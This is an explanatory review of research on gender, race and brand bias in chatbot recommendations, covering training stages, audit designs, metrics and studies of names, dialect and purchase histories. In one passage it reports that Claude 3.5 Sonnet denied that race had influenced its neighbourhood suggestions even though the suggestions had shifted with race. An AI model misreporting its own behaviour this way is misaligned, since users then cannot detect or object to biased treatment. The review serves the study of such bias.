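The pretrained model followed the text closely but was somewhat more one-sided, with even fewer women. The model's picking the most likely word can't be the main reason, because the result hardly changed with the temperature and also appeared at a temperature of 1. Different counting rules may explain part of the difference, since Thaler and colleagues discarded any generated text that mentioned both genders but counted all the gendered words in each sentence of the corpus.

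Post-training reversed the overall skew, so the final version wrote about women more than men in most occupations. Computing became more balanced, but care and office work became less so. Manual jobs stayed comparatively male, and much of the earlier ranking of occupations by gender survived. Some of the change may come from the prompts, because the pretrained model had to complete sentences while the other two answered questions.

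*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) found a similar shift across four successive versions of Olmo 3. Each version wrote short life stories of people in 15 occupations, without being told the person's gender. The odds that the person was a woman were 2.3 times as high as in the pretrained model after training on example answers, 2.8 times as high after training on answer pairs and 3.1 times as high after the final stage. If the pretrained model wrote about women half the time for an occupation, these ratios would raise that share to 70%, 73% and 76%. Carpenters remained overwhelmingly male and secretaries overwhelmingly female.

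Lower temperatures also produced more women. That fits the arithmetic of likelier words, because the model's usual choice was a woman.

Even before post-training, Olmo 3 overstated the share of women in nearly all of 84 candidate occupations compared with US labour statistics, while the first OLMo understated it in most of them. A finding about one model's gender skew may therefore not hold for its successor.

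It is not clear why post-training has this effect. Thaler and colleagues report that the example answers contained 39% female words, which they consider relatively balanced, and that the better answers in the pairs were less male than the worse ones. But men were still the majority in both datasets, so a model could not learn to write mostly about women simply by imitating either one. Gadhia and colleagues checked the example answers for Olmo 3 and found only 7.7% more female than male words. Where those answers mentioned the 15 occupations, they mostly linked them to men. The shift must have another source, perhaps the raters' preferences or the automatic rewards, but nobody has shown this.

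### What post-training leaves in place

Yahia and colleagues looked inside three small models, from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, to find out why the old associations survive. They used activation patching, which takes three runs. In the first, the model reads a sentence such as the one about Italy, and the researchers record its activations, the numbers it calculates for each word at each layer. In the second, they add random noise to the numbers for "Italy" to obscure the cue. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one of the recorded activations. If the preference for the stereotype returns, that activation helps to produce it.

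OLMo 2's preference for the gender-stereotyped sentence, measured as a difference in average log-probability, was 0.241 before post-training. Adding noise to the group word lowered it to about 0.145. Restoring that word's activation at the first layer recovered 70% of the loss, raising the preference to about 0.21.

The researchers then swapped activations between the pretrained and post-trained versions of each model. An activation from the other version restored almost exactly as much of the preference as the model's own activation at the same position. The difference was at most 2.4 percentage points. The post-trained model evidently still uses the representation of "girl" or "Italy" that it formed in pretraining. The strength of the preferences changed only modestly after post-training. For race it fell by 2% to 4% in all three models, while for professions it rose by 14% in one and fell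 by 9% in another.

This evidence is not enough to support Yahia and colleagues' conclusion that effective remedies must begin in pretraining. Post-training had barely changed these models' parameters. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of parameters point in the same direction, the versions before and after post-training scored between 0.987 and 0.9999, so activations unrelated to stereotypes would probably be just as easy to exchange. More than half of the gender preference also remained despite the noise, so part of it may only reflect that the stereotyped word is more common.

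### Rejecting a stereotype and acting on it

If post-training mainly changes how a model responds and leaves its associations alone, the model may reject a stereotype in one conversation and follow it in the next. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) found this in GPT-4 and other models of 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 did very well on the usual tests. When a question about two people gave too little information, it said so 98% of the time, and it overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people".

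Bai and colleagues then adapted the Implicit Association Test. They gave a model two names or groups and a list of words, and told it to write one of the two after each word. To score an answer, they took the share of each group's words that fit the stereotype, added the two shares and subtracted 1. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means that every word was assigned according to the stereotype. In one typical answer, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl", five of them in the humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them in science, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In an answer about race, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black", for a score of 1. Across eight models, the researchers found a bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes. The exceptions were negative associations with Asian and Hispanic names.

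Results from word lists alone could just show that a model has learned what the stereotypes are. They may also reflect familiarity with the test, since psychologists have published the same lists for decades. Bai and colleagues doubt that a model should have no such associations, because it might then be unable to detect a stereotype. Their second test is more relevant to recommendations because the model has to make decisions. They asked it to invent profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple, and to suggest which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. When asked to match a Black and a white applicant with jobs as a secretary and an executive, it was more likely to recommend the Black applicant for the secretary's job. The models declined to answer in only about 20% of the tests.

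In the comparative task, which had two people and two roles, every answer either followed the stereotype or contradicted it. GPT-4 showed a much smaller gap when Bai and colleagues asked about one person at a time, approving of women studying science in 91% of cases and the humanities in 100%.

Stronger associations also went with more biased decisions. With each additional point on the association score, the odds of a decision against the disadvantaged group rose by a factor of 2.7. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its word list was still in the context and may have influenced the decision.

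A model can show both kinds of behaviour because each request is a separate prediction problem. A blunt claim about women resembles many passages in which people object to such claims, and probably many post-training examples. A request to staff two workshops resembles neither, so the answer can follow the ordinary association between "Julia" and "wedding". This explanation fits the patching results, but Bai and colleagues did not test it, and they warn against drawing conclusions about mechanisms from the analogy with human psychology.

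*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) confirmed the pattern, finding that ChatGPT, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B show little stereotyping when asked directly but marked stereotyping in their associations. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check its own answers for bias, it mostly found none. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), by contrast, ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its associations when asked to reconsider. Many current models reason through a problem before they answer, and *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this reduces implicit bias, though only selectively.

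## How to tell a bias from a useful difference

A shopper says she has tightly coiled hair and asks for a conditioner. The chatbot suggests a thick cream, although it suggests a light liquid to most people. Another shopper, Jamal, asks for a college laptop, and the chatbot suggests a cheaper model than it would suggest to someone named Connor. A simple count of differences would flag both answers because both depend on something about the person, but the thick cream is good advice and the cheaper laptop is a bias. Four questions distinguish the two cases: whether the user stated the personal detail, whether it is relevant to the request, whether the user would endorse its use, and whether the difference in recommendations exceeds real differences in demand.

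### Four questions about a personal detail

The shopper with coiled hair stated her hair type because she wanted the chatbot to use it, whereas Jamal's name was merely visible, perhaps from his account. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) tested whether models treat these cases differently. They asked seven models to recommend universities or neighbourhoods. Some requests stated the user's race, as in "keep in mind, I am Black", and others only hinted at it, through a dialect or a mention of something that people associate with one race. Both kinds of request shifted the recommendations towards places with more people of that race, though hints had a smaller effect. A model can also guess wrong from a hint, since people of any race play basketball or like Japanese films.

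Whether a detail about a shopper is relevant to a recommendation depends on the request. Hair type affects how well a conditioner works, but it has no bearing on which laptop can run a spreadsheet, and neither does a first name. Race is a harder case because it correlates with hair type. A chatbot that recommends a cream for coiled hair knowing only a shopper's race is guessing the shopper's hair type when it could have asked.

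A fair model sometimes has to treat groups differently. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 of them favour identical treatment of every group. Their own tests mix questions that call for a distinction with questions that don't. For example, a US clothing shop that bans headgear may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap but has to make reasonable allowance for a hijab. Suppose a model draws the right distinction in 600 of 1,000 questions that call for one, and an unjustified distinction in 200 of 1,000 questions that call for equal treatment. Its difference awareness, the share of the first 1,000 questions in which it draws the right distinction, is 600/1,000 = 0.60. Its contextual awareness, the share of its distinctions that are right, is 600/800 = 0.75. A model that treated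 everyone alike would have a difference awareness of 0.

Researchers can partly test what users endorse. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 530 people from 52 countries, who preferred personalisation based on their own ratings and stated wishes over personalisation based on demographics, chat history or psychological profiles. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their past conversations. Most reactions were curious rather than distressed. Discomfort arose mainly when an inference misrepresented the person or served an unexpected purpose, and participants were much less comfortable with advertisers using the inferences than with the chatbot's provider using them. The sample is small, but the result suggests that Jamal might accept a chatbot's guess about his budget and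 still object if the guess led it to hide better laptops from him.

He can only object if he knows about it, and the chatbot's account is unreliable. Kantharuban's team asked the models afterwards whether race had influenced their answers. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet told Black users it had not, the neighbourhoods it had recommended still had 17.1% Black residents on average, compared with 12.5% when the request gave no clue to race.

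Even a relevant detail the user has stated can have too large an effect. Black users who state their race may well want neighbourhoods with more Black residents. But Llama 3.1 70B recommended them such a narrow set of neighbourhoods that it covered just 7.8% of the Black population of the three cities in the study, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's recommendations covered more than half. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of models that simulate survey respondents, makes a similar comparison. It changes one field of a respondent's profile, such as gender, and compares the resulting shift in the model's answers with the actual difference between groups of people.

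A difference in recommendations can be unfair even when it matches real demand. If people with names like Jamal's spent less on laptops on average, that average would still be a poor guide to his own budget. Demand today can also reflect past discrimination. Kantharuban and colleagues cite redlining, the practice of denying minorities housing and services outside certain areas of US cities, as a reason not to infer people's wishes from their race.

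### Four baselines for brands

For brands, whether a difference is a bias or useful depends mainly on the baseline. In a hypothetical example, 100 people ask a chatbot to recommend a cordless drill for a building site. It names brand A 50 times, B 30 times, C 20 times and D never.

| Baseline | Assumed facts | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Four brands compete, so each should get 25 answers | A gets twice its share and D is shut out |
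| Market share | A has 50% of sales, B 30%, C 15% and D 5% | Almost fair |
| Measured quality | D does best in independent tests | Strong bias against D |
| Stated needs | Only A and B make drills sturdy enough for a building site | Leaving out D is right, and the 20 answers for C are mistakes |

Equal shares of recommendations are a sensible standard when the products are identical, as in an experiment that changes only the brand name. In a real market, a chatbot that met this standard would recommend a poor drill as often as a good one. Comparing recommendations with market share shows whether a chatbot adds to the dominance of large brands or only reproduces it, but a chatbot that matched market share perfectly would never help a new brand grow.

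Quality is closer to what shoppers want, if researchers can measure it. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), ratings, prices and reviews explained 82.4% of the variation in models' rankings, while brand names explained only 1.2%. These percentages depend on how much the tested products differ. Brand had no effect on clearly good or bad products and mattered most for middling ones, so it would probably explain more of the variation in a test of only middling products.

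Stated needs are the best baseline for an individual shopper, but many requests barely state any. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) collected 117 product questions that people had typed into chatbots. Their median length was eight words.

The choice of baseline also matters in real audits. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that how prominently six models recommended a brand had little relation to its salience, or how readily it comes to consumers' minds, but correlated at 0.63 with how often people searched for it on Google. The same recommendations therefore look largely free of popularity bias if popularity means salience, but clearly skewed if it means search volume.

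### Swap tests and repeated requests

In a swap test, researchers send Jamal's request again with the name Connor and compare the answers. One pair of answers proves very little, because the chatbot might suggest two different laptops to Jamal if he asked twice. Uberti-Bona Marin's team asked the chatbots each question three times. On average, only 17.8% of the products in a pair of ChatGPT answers to the same question appeared in both. The figure was 28.7% for Gemini and 42.1% for Google's AI Overviews. These figures are somewhat too low, because the team counted "iPhone 14" and a longer name for the same phone as different products. But Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports a similar result from the research firm SparkToro, which found that ChatGPT and AI Overviews each returned the same list of brands less than 1% of the time.

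Setting the temperature to 0 makes the model always pick the most likely word, but its answers can still vary. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a proposed procedure for brand audits, cites evidence that this variation comes from rounding in the computer's arithmetic and the way servers batch requests.

Researchers therefore have to repeat both versions of a request and check whether answers differ more between the versions than within each one. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) did this with personas, short descriptions of the user that precede a request, such as a founder working alone or a senior manager at a large company. For one version of GPT-5.4 mini, the overlap between brand lists was 0.467 when the persona stayed the same and 0.346 when it changed. Most of the missing overlap between personas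 therefore also occurs for the same persona, but without the repeats a reader might attribute all of it to the change of persona.

A study with more repeats can detect smaller differences. If a model names a brand in half of its answers, a sample of ten answers could easily put the figure anywhere from 20% to 80%. With 40 answers, the number Malthouse and colleagues collected from each model for each product category, it will usually fall between 35% and 65%. Pooling many questions also helps, because the overall pattern can stay stable even when individual lists vary a lot. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) ranked brands by their share of recommendations across 250 questions, and the ranking hardly changed between February and September 2026, with a rank correlation of 0.994.

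Names cause a further difficulty because readers may associate Jamal and Connor with different ages or social classes as well as different races. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses two names per group to separate the effect of a particular name from that of the group, though more names would separate them better.

Any change of wording can also alter an answer, even if the meaning stays the same. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave 919 medical exam questions to the model DeepSeek-R1. Changing the patient's gender altered 14.9% of its answers and rephrasing one sentence altered 14.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In another experiment, they changed the gender or writing style in 100 patient descriptions and tested two Llama models. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the change had a larger effect than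 repeating the same request, but 12 of those 14 effects were no longer significant when the researchers compared them with a paraphrase that replaced a similar amount of text. The amount matters because paraphrases that replaced more text changed answers more often.

A model can be biased even if a gender swap changes its answers no more often than a paraphrase does. Paraphrases might move patients towards and away from treatment equally often, while a gender swap mostly moves women away from it. Yang and colleagues therefore also measured the direction of changes. They gave a model biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Changing a man to a woman lowered the odds of "professor" by about 40%, but the share of answers that changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher than with a paraphrase, because the model usually gave one answer a very high probability.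 Paraphrases may also change the meaning slightly, which makes the comparison a strict test, so a gender effect may exist even if it can't be distinguished from the effect of rewording.

### Four common measures

Recommendation probability is the share of answers that include a brand. Mean reciprocal rank also takes its position into account. An answer counts as 1 if the brand comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and 0 if it is absent. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of these values. Suppose a brand's positions in five answers are 1, 2, absent, 1 and 3:

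Recommendation probability = 4/5 = 0.80

Mean reciprocal rank = (1 + 1/2 + 0 + 1 + 1/3) / 5 = 0.57

A brand that always came third would have a higher recommendation probability (1.00) but a lower mean reciprocal rank (0.33). Which brand does better depends on whether shoppers read the whole list.

Jaccard overlap is the number of items two lists share, divided by the number of distinct items across both. Suppose a chatbot suggests crayons, paints, a sketchbook, an easel and clay for a nephew, and crayons, paints, a sketchbook, a bead kit and stickers for a niece. The lists share three of seven distinct items, so the overlap is 3/7 = 0.43, even though 60% of each list is the same. The measure ignores order and does not show which list is better. *CFaiRLLM* (2024), a method for testing recommendations, therefore takes the lists a model produces with and without a sensitive detail and compares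 them both with each other and with the user's actual preferences.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two distributions, P and Q, by measuring how far each is from their average, M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

The sums run over all the options. Suppose a chatbot's first suggestion is an art kit for 70% of nephews and a toy for 30%, while nieces get each half the time. The average is 60/40, and the calculation is:

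Nephews: 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4) = 0.0216

Nieces: 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204

JSD = (0.0216 + 0.0204) / 2 = 0.021 nats

The divergence, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), ranges from 0 for identical distributions to a maximum of 0.69. A value of 0.021 therefore looks small, although it reflects a gap of 20 percentage points. The divergence also doesn't show which group is favored, and would be the same if nephews got the toy 70% of the time.

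Small samples produce some divergence by chance, even if the chatbot recommends each product half the time to both groups. In that case, with 15 answers per group, the measured divergence would average about 0.017 nats, nearly as much as in the example. With 150 answers per group, it would average about 0.002.

### Designs that mislead

Researchers sometimes report differences that they asked the model to produce. In *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026) had GPT-4o recommend ten products for each of 15 combinations of race and gender. They named the group in the prompt and told the model to explain "why you think [pronouns] would need or benefit from it". Words for hair and skin products were unusually common in the recommendations for Black people, which Xu and colleagues read as a sign of stereotyping. They may be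 right, but the model was also following an instruction to tailor its answer. The experiment shows what GPT-4o associates with these groups when asked to differentiate. To find out whether it differentiates without being asked, researchers would need to use an ordinary request that merely contains a cue about race or gender.

Brand audits can go wrong in the choice of competitors. If researchers count only the brands a model names, they cannot see which ones it leaves out. The choice also changes the baseline. A brand with 20% of the recommendations has an equal share if the model names five brands, but four times an equal share if 20 brands compete in the market. Malthouse and colleagues therefore started from outside data on brands and market shares. They also added some brands from trial answers, so their list depends partly on the models but still includes brands the models leave out.

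Another mistake is to test a model through its API, the interface that software developers use, and assume that the consumer app behaves the same way. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked the app each question, then sent the same question to the API as soon as they had captured the app's answer. On average, ChatGPT's app and API shared only 12.0% of the websites they displayed as sources. The model versions may have differed, so the API itself may not be the cause, but its results were a poor guide to what app users saw.

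Averages can hide biases that point in opposite directions. If a chatbot suggests laptops to women that are $100 cheaper than those it suggests to men for gaming, but $100 more expensive for photo editing, the average difference is zero and both groups of women get skewed advice. Thaler and colleagues found the same average gender skew across occupations in the training text and the final model, although some kinds of job had become more balanced and others less so. Jack and colleagues found that a persona hardly changed whether a model named the leading brands but replaced up to 75% of the mid-sized ones, a contrast that a single average would obscure. Wang and colleagues advise against averaging even across their own eight tests, because each rests on a different judgement about when groups should be treated differently.

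## How a user's gender or race changes the products and media suggested

A chatbot can learn a user's gender or race in four ways: the user may state it, the service may pass on a first name from the account, the request may hint at it through dialect or a mixture of languages, or past purchases or conversations may hint at it. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that models may link names, places, occupations and writing styles to particular tastes even when nobody mentions a group. These four kinds of information differ greatly in how much they change recommendations, so results for one don't reliably predict results for the others.

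### Products for a stated identity

Xu and colleagues describe in the most detail which products a model suggests for people of a stated race and gender. They collected 225 answers from GPT-4o, 15 for each combination of five races and three genders. The prompt ruled out brand names, so the answers list types of product. The prompt also asked why the group would need each item, so an ordinary request might produce smaller differences between groups.

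The study used a method called Marked Words to find the words that set a group's products apart. It compares a word's odds in one group's lists with its odds in a reference group's lists. The paper's worked example uses a few short lists for Asian women and white men, but the published calculation miscounts the words. With the right counts, "rice" makes up 14 of the 28 words for Asian women and none of the 12 for white men. Because the method takes logarithms, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, it adds a small prior to each count. For "rice", the prior is the word's share of all 40 words, 14/40 = 0.35, and the other words share the remaining 0.65.

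Odds for Asian women = (14 + 0.35) / (14 + 0.65) = 0.9795

Odds for white men = (0 + 0.35) / (12 + 0.65) = 0.02767

Log-odds ratio = ln 0.9795 − ln 0.02767 = 3.567

Variance = 1/14.35 + 1/14.65 + 1/0.35 + 1/12.65 = 3.074

z = 3.567 / √3.074 = 2.03

The z-score is the log-odds ratio divided by its standard error, and a word counts as significant if its score is above 1.96. "Rice" only just passes, with a published score of 2.28, even though its odds are about 35 times as high for Asian women as for white men. Nearly all the variance comes from the term 1/0.35, because twelve words are too few to establish how rare "rice" is in recommendations for white men.

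In the full experiment, the following words marked each group's products:

| Group | Significant words |
|---|---|
| Asian | facial, cream, tea, BB (a tinted face cream), sheet, green, masks, rice |
| Black | hair, oil, body, beard, face, balm, lotion, lip, conditioner, wash |
| Latino | none |
| Middle Eastern | smartphone, traditional, air, purifier, perfume |
| White | water, headphones, bottle, smartwatch, reusable, noise-cancelling |
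| Women | none |
| Men | electric, shaver, tracker, smartwatch, coffee, Bluetooth, maker, speaker |
| Nonbinary | water, bottle, reusable, inclusive, skincare, gender-neutral, clothing, comfortable, products, fragrance |

Xu and colleagues write that men had no significant words and that women had six, including "headphones" and "smartwatch", but this doesn't match their table's results for women and men. The table lists exactly those six words in the row for white people, so they probably misread it.

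Some of the words may also have passed by chance. At a threshold of 1.96, about 5 in 100 would do so even if the groups' lists did not really differ, and the method as described does not correct for the number of words tested. "Rice" (2.00) and "smartphone" (1.98) barely passed in the full experiment. The evidence is firmer for "body" in the lists for Black people (3.81), "electric" in those for men (3.80) and "inclusive" in those for nonbinary people (3.96).

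The result for Latino people is less clear than the empty row suggests. A second measure, based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, ranked "hair", "gel" and "cultural" among the words that most distinguished their lists from those for white people. But that measure always ranks some words highest, even when the differences are no larger than chance would produce.

GPT-4o's answers differed more by race than by gender. After the researchers removed words that named a race or gender, a simple classifier identified the race an answer was for with 98% accuracy. Its accuracy for gender was 70% and varied widely. However, the classifier's input included GPT-4o's explanations, which the prompt had asked it to fit to the group.

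The products missing from a list may matter as much as those on it. Each list has ten places, so every extra lotion or balm suggested to a Black shopper takes a place that might go to headphones on a white shopper's list. Xu and colleagues attribute such patterns to the training data, but they did not check how often words for these products appear near mentions of each group in a corpus.

### Films and music for a stated identity

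Research on media recommendations began with FaiRLLM, a test that Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* For each of 500 singers and 500 film directors, they told ChatGPT "I am a fan of" that person and asked for 20 songs or films. Then they repeated the request with one addition, such as "a female fan", and measured the Jaccard overlap between the two lists. If the overlap is higher for one group than for another, the test counts the difference as unfairness.

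In music, gender and race made almost no difference by this measure. The overlap was 0.78 for the gender closest to the neutral list and 0.76 for the one furthest from it, or about 17 shared songs out of 20 for both. For race, the figures were 0.75 and 0.74. The gaps were larger for films, where the overlap ranged from 0.55 to 0.46 for gender (about 14 to 13 shared films) and from 0.49 to 0.33 for race (about 13 to 10).

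Two groups can be equally close to the neutral list and still get different recommendations. If the lists for men and women each include 17 of the neutral songs, the remaining three may be love songs for one group and heavy metal for the other, and the test would find no unfairness. The test can also find unfairness where there is none, because an odd word can change an answer by itself, and one of the race labels was "yellow", which hardly any user would write. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the gaps between groups with the effect of harmless rewording. They found that misspellings such as "Afrian" moved the lists further from the neutral ones than misspellings of "American", so the model apparently still recognised the group.

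Later studies apply the test to newer models. *FairEval* (2025) adds the user's personality and covers ChatGPT 4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. *Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems* (2026) tests Gemini and finds the largest gaps for the same attributes as in 2023: religion, continent, occupation and country in music, and race, country, continent and religion in films. Gender is not among the top four for music or films in either company's model. The 2023 and 2026 results both depend on the same kind of template, however.

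*Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (Gan and Dong, 2026) describes a much better controlled test of GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the small open model Qwen3-8B. The test used real people's film ratings and music listening records, with up to 600 people from each collection. The basic prompt listed 25 films or songs that a person had liked and asked for new ones. A second version also gave the person's gender ("The user's profile: gender is female"), age group, or both. Three other versions only reworded the basic prompt's instruction.

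To compare two lists, they calculated the share of titles that both lists had in their first one, first two, and so on up to their first 20, giving the top positions the most weight. They subtracted this overlap from 1 to get the drift, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no titles in common.

| Recommendations and model | Drift after rewording | Drift after an identity sentence | Difference |
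|---|---|---|---|
| Films, GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.495 | 0.571 | 0.076 |
| Films, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.464 | 0.526 | 0.062 |
| Films, Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.522 | 0.070 |
| Songs, GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.611 | 0.638 | 0.027 |
| Songs, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.583 | 0.616 | 0.033 |
| Songs, Qwen3-8B | 0.576 | 0.624 | 0.048 |

Most of the change would have happened without any mention of identity. Harmless rewording changed GPT-5.6 Terra's film recommendations 87% as much as the identity sentence did. But the identity sentence had the larger effect in all six comparisons, and the smaller differences for songs fit the 2023 result.

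The identity sentence also shifted the lists toward titles that are more popular in the user's group than among all users, even though each prompt already contained 25 examples of the user's own taste. Gan and Dong scored each title's popularity from 0 to 1, both within the group and among all users. A film that scores 0.55 among women and 0.45 overall has an excess of 0.10 for women. The identity sentence raised the average excess by 0.055 to 0.068. In a list of 20 films with no excess, replacing 12 with films that have an excess of 0.10 would raise the average by 0.06.

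This is good evidence that stating an identity can pull recommendations towards a group's average, but it does not isolate the effect of gender. The published figures average the results for gender, age and both together, and the data did not include race. Adding a sentence also changes a prompt differently from rewording an instruction, so adding an irrelevant fact would have been a closer comparison. Gan and Dong calculated the direction of the shift only for lists produced with an identity sentence. They do not report whether those lists predicted people's later choices better than lists produced without one, so it is unclear whether the shift helped anyone.

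### A first name in the account

Most users do not state their gender or race in a request, but a chatbot may have their name. When Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI wrote *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, through either its Memory feature or custom instructions, a user-written profile. The researchers took the opening messages of real chats and had six OpenAI models answer them again for users with different first names. The messages covered 66 common tasks, from recommending restaurants to debugging code.

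There were more than a million messages, too many for people to read every answer, so GPT-4o evaluated them. It received two answers to the same message, one for a typically female name and one for a typically male name, without labels showing which was which. It then classified whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, the reverse would be, or neither would.

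Random variation alone can produce a pair of responses, one to a woman and one to a man, that fits a stereotype. One message asked for 5 projects for "ECE", which the model sometimes interpreted as education and sometimes as engineering. Suppose, for illustration, that it suggests education projects to 60% of women and 40% of men, and engineering projects to the rest. The probability that a random pair fits the stereotype, with education for the woman and engineering for the man, is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The probability of the reverse is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Eloundou and colleagues subtract the second probability from the first to get a net rate of 0.20. If both genders got each kind of project half the time, both probabilities would be 0.25 and the net rate would be 0. In the actual test, the names affected the answers, but the effect disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some".

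The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model in a random sample of English chats. Rates were higher on open-ended tasks, especially writing a story, where GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant differences by gender or race in accuracy, clarity or other aspects of quality.

Rates for race were generally even lower than those for gender. Restaurant recommendations were an exception, as a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. This task is one of the closest to shopping that the researchers discuss. The rates for race are less certain than those for gender because GPT-4o's judgements matched human ones less well. Their correlation with the average human rating was 0.86 for gender, 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and white names, 0.67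 for Black and white names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and white names.

Stereotype rates were about twice as high when the model got the name from Memory as when it got it from custom instructions. This may be because ChatGPT's standing message about custom instructions told the model that the profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

The researchers compared four of the models with earlier versions that had been trained on example answers but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards good answers. On 19 selected samples of chats, mostly single tasks, harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times as common in the earlier versions. The associations with names therefore come from pretraining or the example answers, and reinforcement learning keeps most of them out of the model's replies.

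These results are reassuring about blatant stereotypes but cover little of what a shopper might want to know. If a model suggested slightly cheaper headphones to women, GPT-4o might not call any single pair of answers a harmful stereotype. The researchers looked separately for subtler patterns and found only tiny ones. For example, when GPT-4o judged which of two answers used simpler language, it chose the one for the female name 52.1% of the time. The researchers changed only the name in each message, so the results don't capture any effect of how different groups write.

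### Dialect and mixed languages

In *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026) instead varied how the request was written. They wrote ten restaurant questions each in Southern American English, Indian English, and a mixture of Hindi and English. Each prompt listed 200 names, half of Indian restaurants and half of American ones, and the model had to choose 20. The researchers drew new lists of names 20 times. The table shows how many more Indian restaurants the models chose after questions in Indian English or the mixture than after questions in Southern American English.

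| Model | Indian English | Hindi-English mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.8 more | 5.9 more |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1 more | 2.5 more |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 3.1 more | no significant difference |
| Mistral 7B | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| gpt-oss-120b | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| gpt-oss-20b | no significant difference | fewer (size not given) |

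Mixing Hindi and English changed almost six of Llama 3.1 70B's 20 suggestions, although the user had not asked for Indian food. Some users may welcome the guess, but others who write in both languages every day want different food, such as a burger.

The researchers suggest that OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss models vary less because they reason better and so recognise that the questions mean the same thing. But a real difference may simply have been harder to detect in gpt-oss because the tests had less data for it. The researchers discarded every answer that did not contain exactly 20 names, and the degrees of freedom in their tests, which rise with the number of usable answers, were 303 for gpt-oss and 1,112 for Llama.

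The questions also differ in meaning, not just dialect. One Southern American version asks for "down-home restaurants", while the Indian English version asks for "proper good restaurants". "Down-home" suggests traditional American cooking, so a sensible model should pick more American places. This affects only one question in ten, but the study would be more convincing if all versions of each question had the same meaning.

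Venkateswaran and colleagues repeated the test with products from Walmart, the US retail chain, in seven categories such as beauty, clothing and sports. They again found significant differences, but no pattern that held for all the models. After questions in the Hindi-English mixture, Llama 3.1 70B chose more sports, exercise, home and clothing products and fewer beauty and personal care products. These shifts are not independent, because every list has 20 places and a gain in one category forces a loss elsewhere. The gpt-oss models again showed the smallest differences. No obvious stereotype explains why someone who mixes Hindi and English should get more exercise equipment, so these shifts may come from the wording of the questions.

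A user's dialect can also affect the quality of the advice. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes how to test for this and applies the method to Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus. The study translated shopping questions into five varieties of English, including African American English and Singaporean English, entered them in Amazon's app, and rated each answer for uncertainty and errors. Counting the product categories suggested would miss such a problem, because a model may recommend the same jacket to everyone but misinform some users about whether it is waterproof.

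### A record of purchases

A shop's own assistant may have access to years of a customer's orders. *The LLM Wears Prada* (Luca, Beneduce and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could infer gender from purchase histories. The researchers used Amazon purchase data donated for research by 1,781 women and 1,668 men in the United States, with about 272 items per person. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the product categories from each person's history and asked whether the buyer was male or female.

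The models guessed gender only moderately well, with F1 scores between 0.67 and 0.70, compared with about 0.5 for a coin toss. The F1 score combines the share of guesses for a gender that are right with the share of people of that gender the model identifies. An assistant that guessed its customers' gender this way would probably be wrong about three times in ten.

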